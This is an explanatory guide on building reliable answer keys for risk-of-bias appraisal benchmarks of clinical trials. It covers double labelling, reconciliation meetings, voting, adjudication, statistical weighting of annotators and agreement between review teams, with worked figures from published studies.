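A reasonable planning estimate for one RoB 2 assessment is 30 minutes, excluding training and reconciliation. The table applies this estimate to 200 trials. The last two columns are for a single yes-or-no question, assuming that each annotator is wrong 15% of the time and that errors are independent.

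| Design | Hours | Trials where annotators disagree | Errors that no disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial once | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Every trial once, 40 of them twice | 120 | 10 | 25 |
| Every trial twice | 200 | 51 | 4.5 |
| Every trial three times | 300 | 77 | 0.7 |

Labelling everything twice takes 100 hours more than labelling it once and exposes most of the errors. A third label takes another 100 hours and exposes only about four more errors, but it can still be worthwhile because it helps settle disagreements (discussed in the next section). If errors are correlated, more will stay hidden than the table shows.

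van der Kuil and colleagues used a cheaper arrangement for two new datasets. After practising on five studies that already had labels, an expert annotated each study alone and took any problems to a second expert. That deals with the difficulties the first expert noticed, but confident mistakes go straight into the key.

### Sharing out the work among several annotators

With more than two annotators, the builder has to decide who labels what. Fixed pairs are easy to organise, but if both people in a pair share a habit, their labels will agree and nobody will notice the habit. Rotating the pairs means each person's labels are compared with those of several others.

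In a balanced incomplete block design, no annotator labels every item, but every pair of annotators has the same number of items in common. Young, Reeves and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of bias and reporting completeness of randomised controlled trials*, planned to use this design to measure agreement on RoB 2 in burn care. Six reviewers from different research backgrounds would assess 30 studies, with three reviewers per study.

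The rest follows by counting. Thirty studies with three ratings each make 90 assessments, or 15 per reviewer. On each of those 15 studies a reviewer works alongside two others, which makes 30 pairings. Spread evenly over five colleagues, that is six shared studies with each. In general, for v annotators who each label r items, with k annotators per item,

items shared by each pair = r × (k − 1) / (v − 1)

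which here is 15 × 2 / 5 = 6. The formula must give a whole number, although even then a suitable schedule doesn't always exist.

For this plan it does. Calling the reviewers A to F, ten studies can go to these trios:

ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

Each reviewer appears five times and each pair twice. Using the list three times covers all 30 studies and gives 15 studies per reviewer and six per pair. The builder should shuffle the studies first so that no trio gets all the difficult ones.

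At 30 minutes per assessment, the plan to have three reviewers assess each study takes 45 hours in total, or seven and a half per reviewer. Having all six reviewers assess all 30 studies would take 90 hours. Having only two reviewers assess each study would take 30 hours, but each pair of reviewers would share two studies instead of six.

Six shared studies are still too few to measure how well a particular pair agrees. If two reviewers agree on five of the six, the 95% interval for their true agreement runs from 36% to almost 100%. Young and colleagues planned to calculate Fleiss' kappa across all the reviewers instead. The design also helps to identify an unusual reviewer, because each person's 15 studies provide 30 comparisons with five colleagues. Someone much stricter than the rest will stand out, whereas in a fixed pair there would be no way to tell which of the two was unusual.

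### What a small overlap leaves unknown

Many builders label most items once and a small subset twice, then report agreement on the subset. That agreement helps estimate how reliable the single labels are, but it doesn't show which of them are wrong. In the example above with 40 doubly labelled trials, about 24 of the 160 single labels on each question would be wrong.

The estimate is also rough. If the true agreement on a question is 75%, a sample of 40 trials gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With 20 trials, the number in *ROBoto2*, it is about 19 points. Pooling all 440 signalling questions from those trials only makes the sample look larger (see the section on measuring agreement).

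Rare answers may not turn up in the overlap. About 7% of the reports in ROBoto2 have a high-risk rating for missing data. A random sample of 20 would contain one or two of them on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. The builder would then not know whether annotators can agree on a flaw that the benchmark is supposed to test. Adding trials with suspected flaws to the overlap helps, as long as the builder reports them separately or weights the results so that they don't distort the overall agreement figure.

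The annotators shouldn't know which trials are in the overlap, or they may label those more carefully than the rest. The overlap should also run through the whole project and include every annotator. If two people both label the same 20 trials in the first week, their agreement is weak evidence about the work of a third annotator who joins later, or about their own work three months later.

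## Turning two or more labels into one

When annotators disagree, a benchmark builder can have them talk it over, ask someone else to decide, or combine their labels with a formula. The builder should choose the method before seeing the disagreements, to avoid being tempted to pick whichever one gives the answers they expected.

### A reconciliation meeting

Suppose two annotators have appraised a trial of an exercise programme for back pain, in which 200 people rated their own pain. A coordinator compares their locked first-pass labels and lists the questions the two answered differently. The list follows the order of the appraisal tool, because an early answer can decide whether later questions apply. Differences such as "yes" versus "probably yes" can stay off the list if the gold label won't distinguish them.

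Before they meet, both annotators write down the passage and the rule behind each of their disputed answers. Otherwise, whoever speaks second may adapt their reasons to what they have just heard. At the meeting, they take one question at a time, open the report at both passages and find out why their answers differ.

| Question | First annotator | Second annotator | Why they differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
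| Were outcome data available for nearly all participants? | Yes, 192 of 200 gave pain scores | No, 171 of 200 finished the programme | The second annotator counted the wrong people | Yes (96%, above the guide's 95% threshold) |
| Did staff conceal the allocation sequence? | Probably yes, they used sealed envelopes | No information | The first annotator forgot the guide's rule that envelopes must also be opaque and numbered | No information |
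| Is it likely that knowing the treatment influenced the pain ratings? | Probably yes | Probably no | They read the same passage, and the guide has no rule | Goes to an adjudicator |

The trial's flow chart shows that the second annotator miscounted, so they correct the count immediately. They can resolve the question about concealment by checking the guide. They also disagree about the pain ratings, though neither has misread anything. They can discuss this briefly, but if neither is convinced, they should refer the question to someone else.

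After correcting one answer, an annotator may have to answer questions they had skipped. If this trial had turned out to have too much missing data, the first annotator would have had to answer RoB 2's follow-up questions about the dropouts. They should do that alone, before hearing the second annotator's answers.

A disagreement can also show that annotators have been using different rules. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. While discussing their disagreements, they discovered that some of them had been looking for fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of vision, instead of the one disc diameter specified in the protocol. They then rechecked every image that the difference could have affected. An appraisal team that discovers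 such a difference should likewise recheck the trials on which its annotators had agreed.

The coordinator can also add some agreed answers to the list without marking them. If two annotators are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, as in the previous section's example, they give the same wrong answer on 2.25% of questions and agree on 74.5%. About 3% of their agreed answers are therefore wrong, so rechecking 50 of them would turn up one or two errors.

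Published studies often describe the consensus meeting in a single sentence. In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tested ROBUST-RCT, a newer and simpler risk-of-bias tool with six items. Three medical students rated nine trials independently, then settled their differences in a consensus meeting, with an experienced epidemiologist available for conceptual questions. Before the meeting, their agreement across 54 judgements was a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.68). The students finished their consensus four days before the researchers ran any AI model, so the models' answers couldn't influence the answer key. The paper doesn't report how many judgements the meeting changed, or why.

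In Huang and colleagues' RoB 2 study, which timed reviewers at 31.5 minutes per trial, three experienced reviewers trained for a week, independently assessed 46 trials, and then reached consensus. On the 40 trials used for testing, their kappa before discussion ranged from 0.27 for deviations from the assigned treatment to 0.87 for missing data, so they had far more disagreement to resolve in some domains than in others.

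The reviewers also agreed on a convention for unblinded patients who rated their own symptoms. They counted the patients' knowledge of their treatment as a possible influence on the ratings, whereas some Cochrane teams had answered "no" because a blinded member of staff collected the ratings. The reviewers rated 17 of the 40 trials as raising some concerns about measurement, while the Cochrane teams rated only four that way.

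### How a meeting goes wrong

Annotators can agree on a label without working out which of them is right. If one rates a domain "low" and the other "high", they might compromise on "some concerns", a rating that neither of them believed. They might trade, with one giving way on blinding and the other on dropouts. Or the junior annotator might defer to the senior one. If both annotators are equally accurate, trading and deferring do no better than picking one of their labels at random, so the second label doesn't make the final one more accurate.

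A builder can check for deference by counting how often each annotator's first-pass label becomes the final one after a dispute. Suppose one annotator wins 27 of 30 disputes. That annotator may be more accurate, but if the two have error rates of 10% and 20%, the more accurate one should be right in only about 69% of their disputes. If the correct answer always won, that annotator would win 27 or more of the 30 less than 1% of the time. The builder could then give the 30 questions to a third person, with both answers and reasons but no names. If that person chooses the other annotator's answer in many more than 3 cases, status or stubbornness probably decided the meetings.

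An expert's agreement with the final consensus can be ambiguous on its own. In the study by Krause and colleagues, one specialist's original grades matched the panel's consensus with a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two. That specialist may have been more accurate or more persuasive.

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied how discussions end. In the study, 316 crowdworkers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic, or whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The workers first labelled items alone. Software then put them in groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed the item in two rounds of text chat. Some people dropped out, which left 206 groups split two to one and 102 split one to one.

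Groups were more likely to agree if one member did most of the writing. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of agreement were about five times as high in a group where one member wrote almost nothing as in a group whose members all wrote equally. This could mean that someone had a decisive argument, leaving the others little to add, or that the quiet members gave up. The study can't separate these explanations, but a builder who finds that most consensus labels come from unequal discussions has reason to check which happened.

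The design of the experiment included several safeguards that an appraisal team could copy:

- Workers used pseudonyms, so nobody could defer to rank.
- Each worker cast a final vote privately, without seeing the others' final votes.
- Workers could vote "irresolvable" instead of choosing a label.
- Workers with few disagreements got extra items to label, so agreeing with others in the first round didn't save them any work.

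The older research that Schaekermann and colleagues review also gives reasons for caution. Nemeth found that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and ended up more confident, so confidence after a meeting is poor evidence that the label is right. Kiesler and Sproull found that time limits led people to exchange fewer arguments and polarised the discussion. A coordinator with 200 trials to get through will want a time limit, but if the pair still disagree when it runs out, the question should go to an adjudicator, without pressure on them to agree.

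### Voting

The simplest alternative to discussion is to collect three independent labels and take the majority. If each annotator is right 85% of the time, all three are right on 0.85³ = 61.4% of yes-or-no questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 32.5%. The majority is therefore right on 93.9%.

When the first two annotators agree, a third can't change the majority, so the builder can get the same result by having the third label only the 25.5% of questions on which the first two disagree. This takes an average of 2.26 labels per question instead of 3.

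A builder could also drop every question on which the annotators disagree. Two annotators agree on 74.5% of questions and are both right on 72.25%, so 72.25/74.5 = 97.0% of the remaining answers are right, but this removes about a quarter of the questions.

These figures hold only if the annotators' errors are independent. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which annotators guess on a fifth of the questions.

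| Rule | Labels per question | Questions kept | Right answers, independent errors | Right answers, a fifth of questions hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1 | 100% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 100% | 93.9% | 89.1% |
| Third label on disputed questions only | 2.26 (2.19 if a fifth are hard) | 100% | 93.9% | 89.1% |
| Disputed questions dropped | 2 | 74.5% (80.6% if a fifth are hard) | 97.0% | 93.4% |

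A third label helps less when some questions are hard, because the third annotator finds them hard too. If a fifth of the questions are hard, they cause over half of the disputes, and the third annotator is right on 71% of disputed questions, compared with 85% if errors are independent. To do as well as a third label, a pair that discusses its disputes has to settle the same percentage correctly in each case.

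Using a third annotator only for disputes also reduces hours less than it reduces labels. The third annotator can't answer a question about dropouts without reading much of the trial report. With 22 questions per trial and a 25.5% chance of dispute on each, almost every trial has at least one dispute, so the third annotator has to open nearly every report.

Voting works worst on flaws that are easy to overlook. Suppose a footnote reveals that the nurse who measured the outcome knew which treatment each patient was getting, and each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing it. At least two of three will notice it only 35% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than a single annotator. But at least one will notice it 78% of the time, and that person can show the others the footnote.

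A vote can also give different answers depending on what people vote on. Imagine that three annotators each find a problem in a different RoB 2 domain:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domains 4 and 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Some concerns | Low | Low | Low | Some concerns |
| Second annotator | Low | Some concerns | Low | Low | Some concerns |
| Third annotator | Low | Low | Some concerns | Low | Some concerns |
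| Majority in each column | Low | Low | Low | Low | Some concerns |

Three annotators might each find a problem in a different domain of a trial, so that all three rate it as raising some concerns overall. If the builder takes the majority rating in each domain and then applies RoB 2's rule, the overall rating is low risk of bias. Discussion would bring out all three problems, which might all be real. A builder who uses voting anyway has to decide in advance whether to apply it to signalling questions, domains or overall ratings, and should check how often the choice changes the overall rating.

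With three or more possible answers, a vote may also produce no majority. Medical studies handle this in different ways. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* had three ophthalmologists grade 1,001 eyes on a five-step scale and discarded any eye that received three different grades. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* used two graders, added a third if they disagreed about whether disease was present, and took the median grade. A median makes some sense for stages of a disease, but not for signalling questions, whose answers can't be fully ordered.

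### What an adjudicator knows

The figure of 93.9% assumes that the third person labels disputed questions as independently as the first two did. Adjudicators usually see both earlier labels, and often the reasons and names behind them. The third label then partly depends on the first two, and the key can end up better or worse than with an independent label. In the table, r is again the share of disputes settled correctly:

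| How the adjudicator decides | r | Right answers in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the senior annotator, who is no more accurate | 50% | 85.0% |
| Does so half the time, and otherwise labels independently | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| Labels independently | 85% | 93.9% |
| Checks both annotators' evidence and finds most slips | 95% | 96.5% |

An adjudicator can judge independently and still consider the earlier experts' reasons by labelling the question before seeing their answers, then reading both sets of reasons with the names removed and making a final decision. The builder can then see how often the reasons changed the adjudicator's mind. The form should also let the adjudicator give a different answer, since both earlier answers may be wrong.

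For an adjudicator, reading the annotators' reasons doesn't replace reading the trial. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues in which crowdworkers saw one argument for each of two answers and had limited access to the source text. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, and adding a second round didn't help either. An adjudicator who sees only the annotators' two paragraphs is in much the same position.

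*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) used both discussion and adjudication. Its benchmark, SciConBench, compares AI-written conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, one fact at a time. Two medical doctors labeled facts in two tasks to test the AI model that does the grading. In the first, they decided whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or did not support each fact in an AI-written conclusion. In the second, they decided whether the AI-written conclusion covered each fact in the review's conclusion. Each doctor spent about six minutes per fact, or roughly 25 hours on all 248.

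| Task | First round, disagreements | Second round, disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review support the fact? | 18 of 50 | 22 of 79 |
| Does the AI's conclusion cover the fact? | 10 of 46 | 10 of 73 |

The doctors discussed their disagreements after the first round and refined the guidelines. A third doctor independently reviewed any disagreements left unresolved in each round. Jung and colleagues interpret the drop in disagreement as a sign of better calibration. That is plausible, but with so few facts, the drop on either task could easily be due to chance.

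The AI grader agreed with the final labels much more often than with either doctor's own labels. On the first task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini agreed with one doctor on 70.7% of facts, with the other on 68.3%, and with the final labels on 83.0%. Reconciliation probably removed some of the doctors' mistakes. However, Jung and colleagues had picked the model, prompt and settings that scored best against the final labels, which inflates the 83.0% figure.

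Vidor and colleagues suggest that an AI model could break ties between two human reviewers. This may be sensible for a review team, but it is a bad idea for a benchmark because it inflates that model's score. Suppose the model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and each person on 85%, with all errors independent. If a third person settles the disputes, the model scores 76.4% against the answer key. If the model settles them itself, the key is slightly less accurate, but the model scores 83.8% because it matches the key on every disputed question.

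### Dropping whatever reviewers dispute

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions on which its reviewers were unanimous. Each question comes with the abstracts of two to four studies, and a system has to decide whether their findings conflict and what conclusion the evidence supports. An AI agent proposed a category and usually a reference answer for each question. Two reviewers with domain expertise then independently checked whether the category was correct, the answer fitted the question, and the abstracts fully supported the answer.

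The two reviewers started with 5,000 questions. They agreed about 88% of the time on each check, and both passed 4,165 questions on all three checks. An AI filter then applied the same criteria to those questions and left 3,602.

| Category | Candidates | Final benchmark | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings are compatible | 1,500 | 1,440 | 96% |
| Evidence is insufficient | 500 | 481 | 96% |
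| Apparent conflict, explained by differences between the studies | 1,500 | 901 | 60% |
| Substantive conflict, which the abstracts don't explain | 1,500 | 780 | 52% |

The two kinds of conflict account for 94% of the questions removed. Among substantive conflicts, the reviewers kept those where one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example by a randomised trial when the other rested on a preliminary laboratory finding. Those questions have a defensible answer, but they exclude the closest calls, where appraisal is hardest.

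Even so, models did far worse on substantive conflicts than on any other category. When told the category and how to handle it, Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the reference conclusion on 33.9% of these conflicts, the best result of eight models, and on 80.8% of questions overall. If the categories had kept the same proportions as among the original candidate questions, the same category scores would give 75.7% overall. It could be lower if the removed questions were harder than the ones that stayed.

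Some of the questions were rightly removed, because the AI agent had misclassified them or written a poor answer, but the reviewers could have corrected many of these. A rule that only lets reviewers confirm or reject removes hard questions that have fixable errors. It also makes every reviewer start from the AI's proposal, which encourages the anchoring described in the previous section.

Labels on hard questions can still be wrong when annotators are unanimous. In the example where a fifth of the questions are hard, two annotators agree on half of the hard ones by luck. Dropping the disputed questions reduces the hard ones from 20% of the benchmark to about 12%. Half of the hard questions that remain have the wrong answer, so a system that appraised them perfectly would lose points on that half.

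An AI filter also tends to remove questions that AI models answer differently from people. If a builder dropped every question on which a particular model disagreed with the reviewers, that model would score 100% on the benchmark, and similar models would score too well. An AI check is safer if it only flags questions for people to look at again.

### Weighting annotators by their record

A majority vote counts everyone equally, even if one annotator is much more reliable than the others. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way of estimating each annotator's reliability without an answer key. It uses an algorithm called expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the annotators:

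1. Start with a provisional answer for each question, such as the majority vote, expressed as probabilities.
2. Treat those as the truth and estimate how often each annotator says "yes" when the answer is yes, and how often when it is no. Also estimate how common each answer is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question, giving more weight to annotators with better records.
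4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the algorithm estimates that one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, whatever the true answer, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. The first says "yes" and the others say "no". The odds in favour of "yes" are

(0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70) × (0.30/0.70) = 3.5

or a probability of about 78%. The reliable annotator outvotes the other two, and the builder gets a measure of how uncertain the answer is.

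*Annotation, disagreement, and consensus* (2024) describes a study by Passonneau and Carpenter that recommends this kind of probabilistic model over a plain majority vote. Their crowdsourced data cost less than half as much as conventionally collected data. They also found that high agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels, since a model can correct for annotators who make predictable mistakes.

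The method is less suited to a small expert panel. With two annotators and a yes-or-no question, there are five unknowns, namely two rates for each annotator and the frequency of "yes". The labels supply only three independent numbers, which isn't enough to estimate who is more reliable without further assumptions. Three annotators who label the same items supply just enough, but rare flaws are still a problem. If 7% of trials are at high risk from missing data, as in *ROBoto2*, an annotator who labels 100 trials will see about seven with the flaw, far too few to estimate how often that person catches it.

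The basic model also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. If two of three annotators share a wrong habit, the algorithm may rate them as more reliable than the third. *MicroTalk*, which describes a system in which crowdworkers exchange arguments, points out that such methods fail on very difficult problems where most workers are wrong. *Cicero* (2019) makes a similar point about questions on which individual judgments are unreliable. For example, if two annotators miss an important footnote and the third catches it, weighting the labels can recover the right answer only if the third already has a much better record.

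### Experiments on discussion and voting

Krause and colleagues came closest to directly comparing majority vote with discussion, because they recorded both the majority of the three specialists' first grades and the consensus after discussion. The specialists graded 1,813 usable images on a five-step scale. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 of them (6%), raising the severity on 97 and lowering it on 16. Of the 125 images with a consensus grade of mild disease, 58 had a majority grade of healthy. The majority vote also missed 25 of the 210 cases with a consensus grade of moderate or worse.

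One would expect this pattern if individuals overlook small signs and point them out to each other. Further evidence comes from three ophthalmologists who graded the same images separately. Their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 images. A specialist who reviewed these attributed 36% of the disagreements to tiny bulges in blood vessels that the ophthalmologists had missed. Another 20% involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, which someone who has seen the same speck in many images can recognise.

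But the consensus was the reference standard, so the experiment can't show that the changes were improvements. The table would look the same if discussion had led the panel to overdiagnose disease. The specialist who assigned the reasons also worked from the consensus. An independent test, such as a scan that shows the retina in cross-section, would have been better evidence.

The choice of answer key affected how much Google's AI model for grading the images appeared to have improved. The researchers measured the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen image with moderate or worse disease above one without. Against the majority vote, the older version scored 0.952 and the newer one 0.986. Against the consensus, they scored 0.942 and 0.986, so the measured improvement was about 30% larger.

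*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared three grading procedures by running each one twice. Experienced readers graded photographs of 129 eyes in three ways: two readers with a senior adjudicator, a majority of three or more readers, and a single reader. Weighted kappa between the two runs was above 0.8 for all three and highest for the majority. However, the majority rule left 11% of images ungradable, against 1.5% for the others, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out difficult images. Domalpally and colleagues preferred two readers with an adjudicator for this reason, which also applies to a benchmark that needs hard items.

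Experts can also discuss disagreements remotely. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel met in person, while the other four worked remotely, passing each disputed image round until everyone agreed. The remote panels' grades matched the in-person panel's with weighted kappas of 0.92 to 0.96. The two remote panels that also had to grade specific features of each image needed fewer rounds. RoB 2's signalling questions break a judgement down in this way, which is a good reason to reconcile the answers to them before the domain ratings.

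Experiments with crowdworkers offer a better check on accuracy, because some of their questions have known answers. In the *MicroTalk* experiments, workers were asked to justify their answers, and others were asked to reconsider theirs after reading a counterargument. Accuracy improved on a difficult language task. Schaekermann and colleagues likewise conclude that discussion can improve accuracy, and that the verbal exchange itself matters. They compared workers who discussed their answers with workers who saw only that others disagreed and workers who only looked again, but these last two groups had just 26 and 24 members. Only 25 of the 40 sentences about people and places had known answers.

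Their results on which disputes people can settle probably apply to appraisal more directly. When every member of a group blamed the disagreement on the subjective nature of the case, the odds of agreeing were about a ninth of those in a group where nobody did. When every member blamed a vague definition or contradictory evidence, the odds were about a quarter of those in a group where nobody did. In RoB 2, "nearly all participants" is vague until the guide sets a threshold, and whether patients' expectations influenced their pain scores is partly subjective. More discussion is unlikely to settle either question, but a new rule could settle the first.

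Discussion should therefore help most when one annotator has found something in the report that the other missed. In da Costa's experiment, the students who had heard only a lecture fit this pattern, but no group in that experiment combined its labels by voting.

A builder could run a better test at modest cost by collecting three first-pass labels on each of 100 trials and then having two of the three annotators, chosen at random, discuss their disagreements. For factual questions, such as how staff concealed the allocation sequence, the builder could ask the trials' investigators for the answers. The builder could then compare both the majority vote and the discussed labels with those answers instead of with another panel's opinion.

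## Whether a second team would reach the same labels

After a team settles its disagreements, each question has one consensus label, but another team might have settled on a different one. Inter-consensus agreement is how closely separate teams' consensus labels match. Analysts calculate it with the same formulas as inter-annotator agreement, counting each team as one annotator.

### Why agreement inside a team isn't enough

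Suppose one team treats outcome data as nearly complete if at least 95% of participants have data, and another team requires only 80%. Neither team makes mistakes, so the members of each team always agree with each other. If 30 of 100 trials have data for at least 80% but less than 95% of participants, the two teams' consensus labels match on the other 70.

*Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* found that most review teams were consistent within their own review, but judgements differed greatly between reviews. Only 34 of 729 Cochrane reviews gave different ratings for the same explanation within one review, such as rating "no missing data" as low risk for one trial and unclear for another.

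If annotators made only independent slips, teams would agree more often than individuals do, because reconciliation removes many of the slips. In the earlier example, each annotator is wrong on 15% of yes-or-no questions, so two annotators agree on 74.5% of them. If each two-person team settles 80% of its disputes correctly, two teams agree on 86.4%. But if the two teams' rules give opposite answers on a fifth of the questions, the teams agree on only 72%, while annotators in the same team still agree on 74.5%. A builder who finds that teams agree no more often than individuals should therefore suspect that the teams are using different rules.

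### Four centres and 30 trials

*Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments* (Hartling, Hamm and Milne, 2012) tested whether different teams reach the same labels with the original Cochrane tool. Two reviewers at each of four North American research centres independently assessed the same 30 trials, then reached consensus. All the reviewers had practised on five trials and discussed their disagreements by teleconference, and they shared a set of decision rules.

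Agreement was highest on how investigators generated the random sequence, with a kappa of 0.79 between individual reviewers and 0.60 between the centres' consensus labels. For the other domains, kappa between individual reviewers ranged from 0.24 to 0.37. Between centres, it was 0.37 for allocation concealment and 0.27 for other sources of bias, but only 0.05 to 0.09 for the remaining domains. Reviewers within each centre had settled their differences through discussion, but the centres' labels still differed. Hartling and colleagues attribute disagreements more often to different interpretations of the tool than to reviewers finding different information in the reports.

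The size of the drop is uncertain because the individual figures come from 154 trials and a weighted kappa, while the consensus figures come from 30 trials and Fleiss' kappa. The researchers chose 30 trials because the reviewers had limited time.

Tools for appraising systematic reviews have the same problem. *Quality and risk of bias appraisals of systematic reviews are inconsistent* used AC1 to measure agreement between centres on the overall judgement. Agreement ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 for AMSTAR 2 and from −0.21 to 0.56 for ROBIS, a tool for assessing risk of bias in reviews.

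### An outside panel against Cochrane's reviewers

*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues), the study of 109 physical therapy trials mentioned earlier, compared an outside panel's consensus labels with the ratings in 17 Cochrane reviews. The panel's six members trained together on ten other trials, met regularly, and worked in pairs without seeing the published ratings. The table gives weighted kappa.

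| Item | Between panel members | Panel's consensus against Cochrane's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Selective reporting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Other bias | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.02 |

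The two largest drops are on allocation concealment and incomplete data, for which the panel had precise rules of its own. It accepted envelopes only if they were sealed, opaque and sequentially numbered, and it rated any trial with more than 20% dropouts as high risk. Such rules help panel members agree with one another, but the Cochrane reviewers had never seen them.

Cochrane's reviewers generally gave trials higher overall risk ratings than the panel did. They rated 66 of 108 trials as high risk, while the panel rated 31 as high risk. On 45 trials, Cochrane's rating was "high" and the panel's was "unclear". The two groups also gave different overall ratings to at least 13 of the 17 meta-analyses.

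Some of the disagreement may come from the reviews and the panel rating different outcomes. Twelve of the reviews didn't clearly specify which outcome they had assessed, and eight combined all outcomes in one rating, whereas the panel chose a single outcome. But allocation concealment doesn't depend on the outcome, and agreement on it still fell from 0.79 to 0.30. In four reviews, one person made the ratings and another verified them, so those labels didn't come from two independent assessments.

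### The same study in several reviews

Researchers can also measure inter-consensus agreement without collecting new labels, by finding studies that several reviews have already rated. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* (Saadi, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) did this for ROBINS-I, the tool for non-randomised studies. Among reviews on five common reasons for hospital admission, such as heart failure and pneumonia, it identified 903 that used the tool. These reviews cited 51,676 references, including 171 studies that at least two reviews had rated with ROBINS-I for matching outcomes.

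| Domain | Same rating (%) | Kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | 60.5 | 0.396 | 0.495 |
| Selection of participants | 58.6 | 0.285 | 0.489 |
| Classification of interventions | 60.5 | 0.274 | 0.517 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 70.3 | 0.393 | 0.645 |
| Missing data | 54.9 | 0.222 | 0.442 |
| Measurement of outcomes | 55.6 | 0.131 | 0.464 |
| Selection of the reported result | 64.8 | 0.326 | 0.575 |
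| Overall | 63.0 | 0.404 | 0.533 |

The 95% interval for the overall kappa runs from 0.281 to 0.526. ROBINS-I has four levels of risk plus "no information", and this kappa is unweighted, so giving partial credit for ratings one level apart could raise it.

The reviewers may also have been answering different questions. Reviewers using ROBINS-I are meant to judge a study against an imagined randomised trial that the study imitates. One team might use a study of a diabetes drug to estimate the effect of starting the drug, while another might use it to estimate the effect of staying on it. The two teams could then correctly give different ratings for the same outcome. Readers usually can't check whether this happened, because few reviews describe the imagined trial. In *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*, which covers 492 reviews, that description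 was among several items that only 1% to 20% of reviews reported.

Other disagreements come from misusing the tool. Igelström, Campbell and colleagues found that 20% of 124 reviews had modified the rating scale and 20% had understated the overall risk (*Cochrane's risk of bias tool for non-randomized studies (ROBINS-I) is frequently misapplied*, 2021). Saadi and colleagues assume that two people agreed on each published rating, which is likely but not certain.

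Three studies have compared overlapping Cochrane reviews that used the older tool for randomised trials. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials* (Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,604 trials on all topics. *Inter-review agreement of risk-of-bias judgments varied in Cochrane reviews* (Könsgen, Barcot and colleagues, 2020) covered 376 trials on tobacco. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covered 78 trials on high blood pressure. The table shows how often reviews gave a trial the same rating.

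| Item | All topics | Tobacco | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 81% | 80% | 24% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 71% | 40% | 47% |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 67% | 67% | 95% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 57% | 64% | 75% |

Sequence generation looks like the most reproducible item in the first two columns and the least reproducible in the third. A benchmark builder therefore can't assume that a reliability figure from another field holds for their own trials.

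### Fifty trials with three sets of ratings

Gandhi and colleagues provide the most recent comparison for RoB 2. Their masked panel, the original review authors and ChatGPT-o3 all rated the same 50 trials, one from each of 50 meta-analyses. Three panel members rated each trial, looked up its registry entry if it had one, and resolved differences by discussion or through a fourth person.

| Comparison, overall rating | Same rating | Weighted kappa |
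|---|---|---|
| Panel members with one another | 70% | 0.56 |
| Panel's consensus and review authors | 54% | 0.36 |
| Panel's consensus and ChatGPT-o3 | 46% | 0.23 |
| Review authors and ChatGPT-o3 | 36% | 0.14 |

Graded against the panel's labels, the review authors would score 54%, only eight points more than the model. With 50 trials, the 95% interval for their score runs from about 39% to 68%, so their lead could easily be due to chance.

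In the trial-by-trial ratings, the panel was stricter than the review authors on 19 of the 23 trials where they differed. The panel rated five trials as high risk for missing data, and the review authors rated none of the five as high risk. If the panel was right, an answer key based on the published ratings would penalise a system for noticing these problems. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that review authors may have an incentive to be lenient, because lower risk of bias makes their conclusions look stronger. Another possible reason is that the two groups rated different results from the same trial, since the paper describes no step to ensure that they rated the same one.

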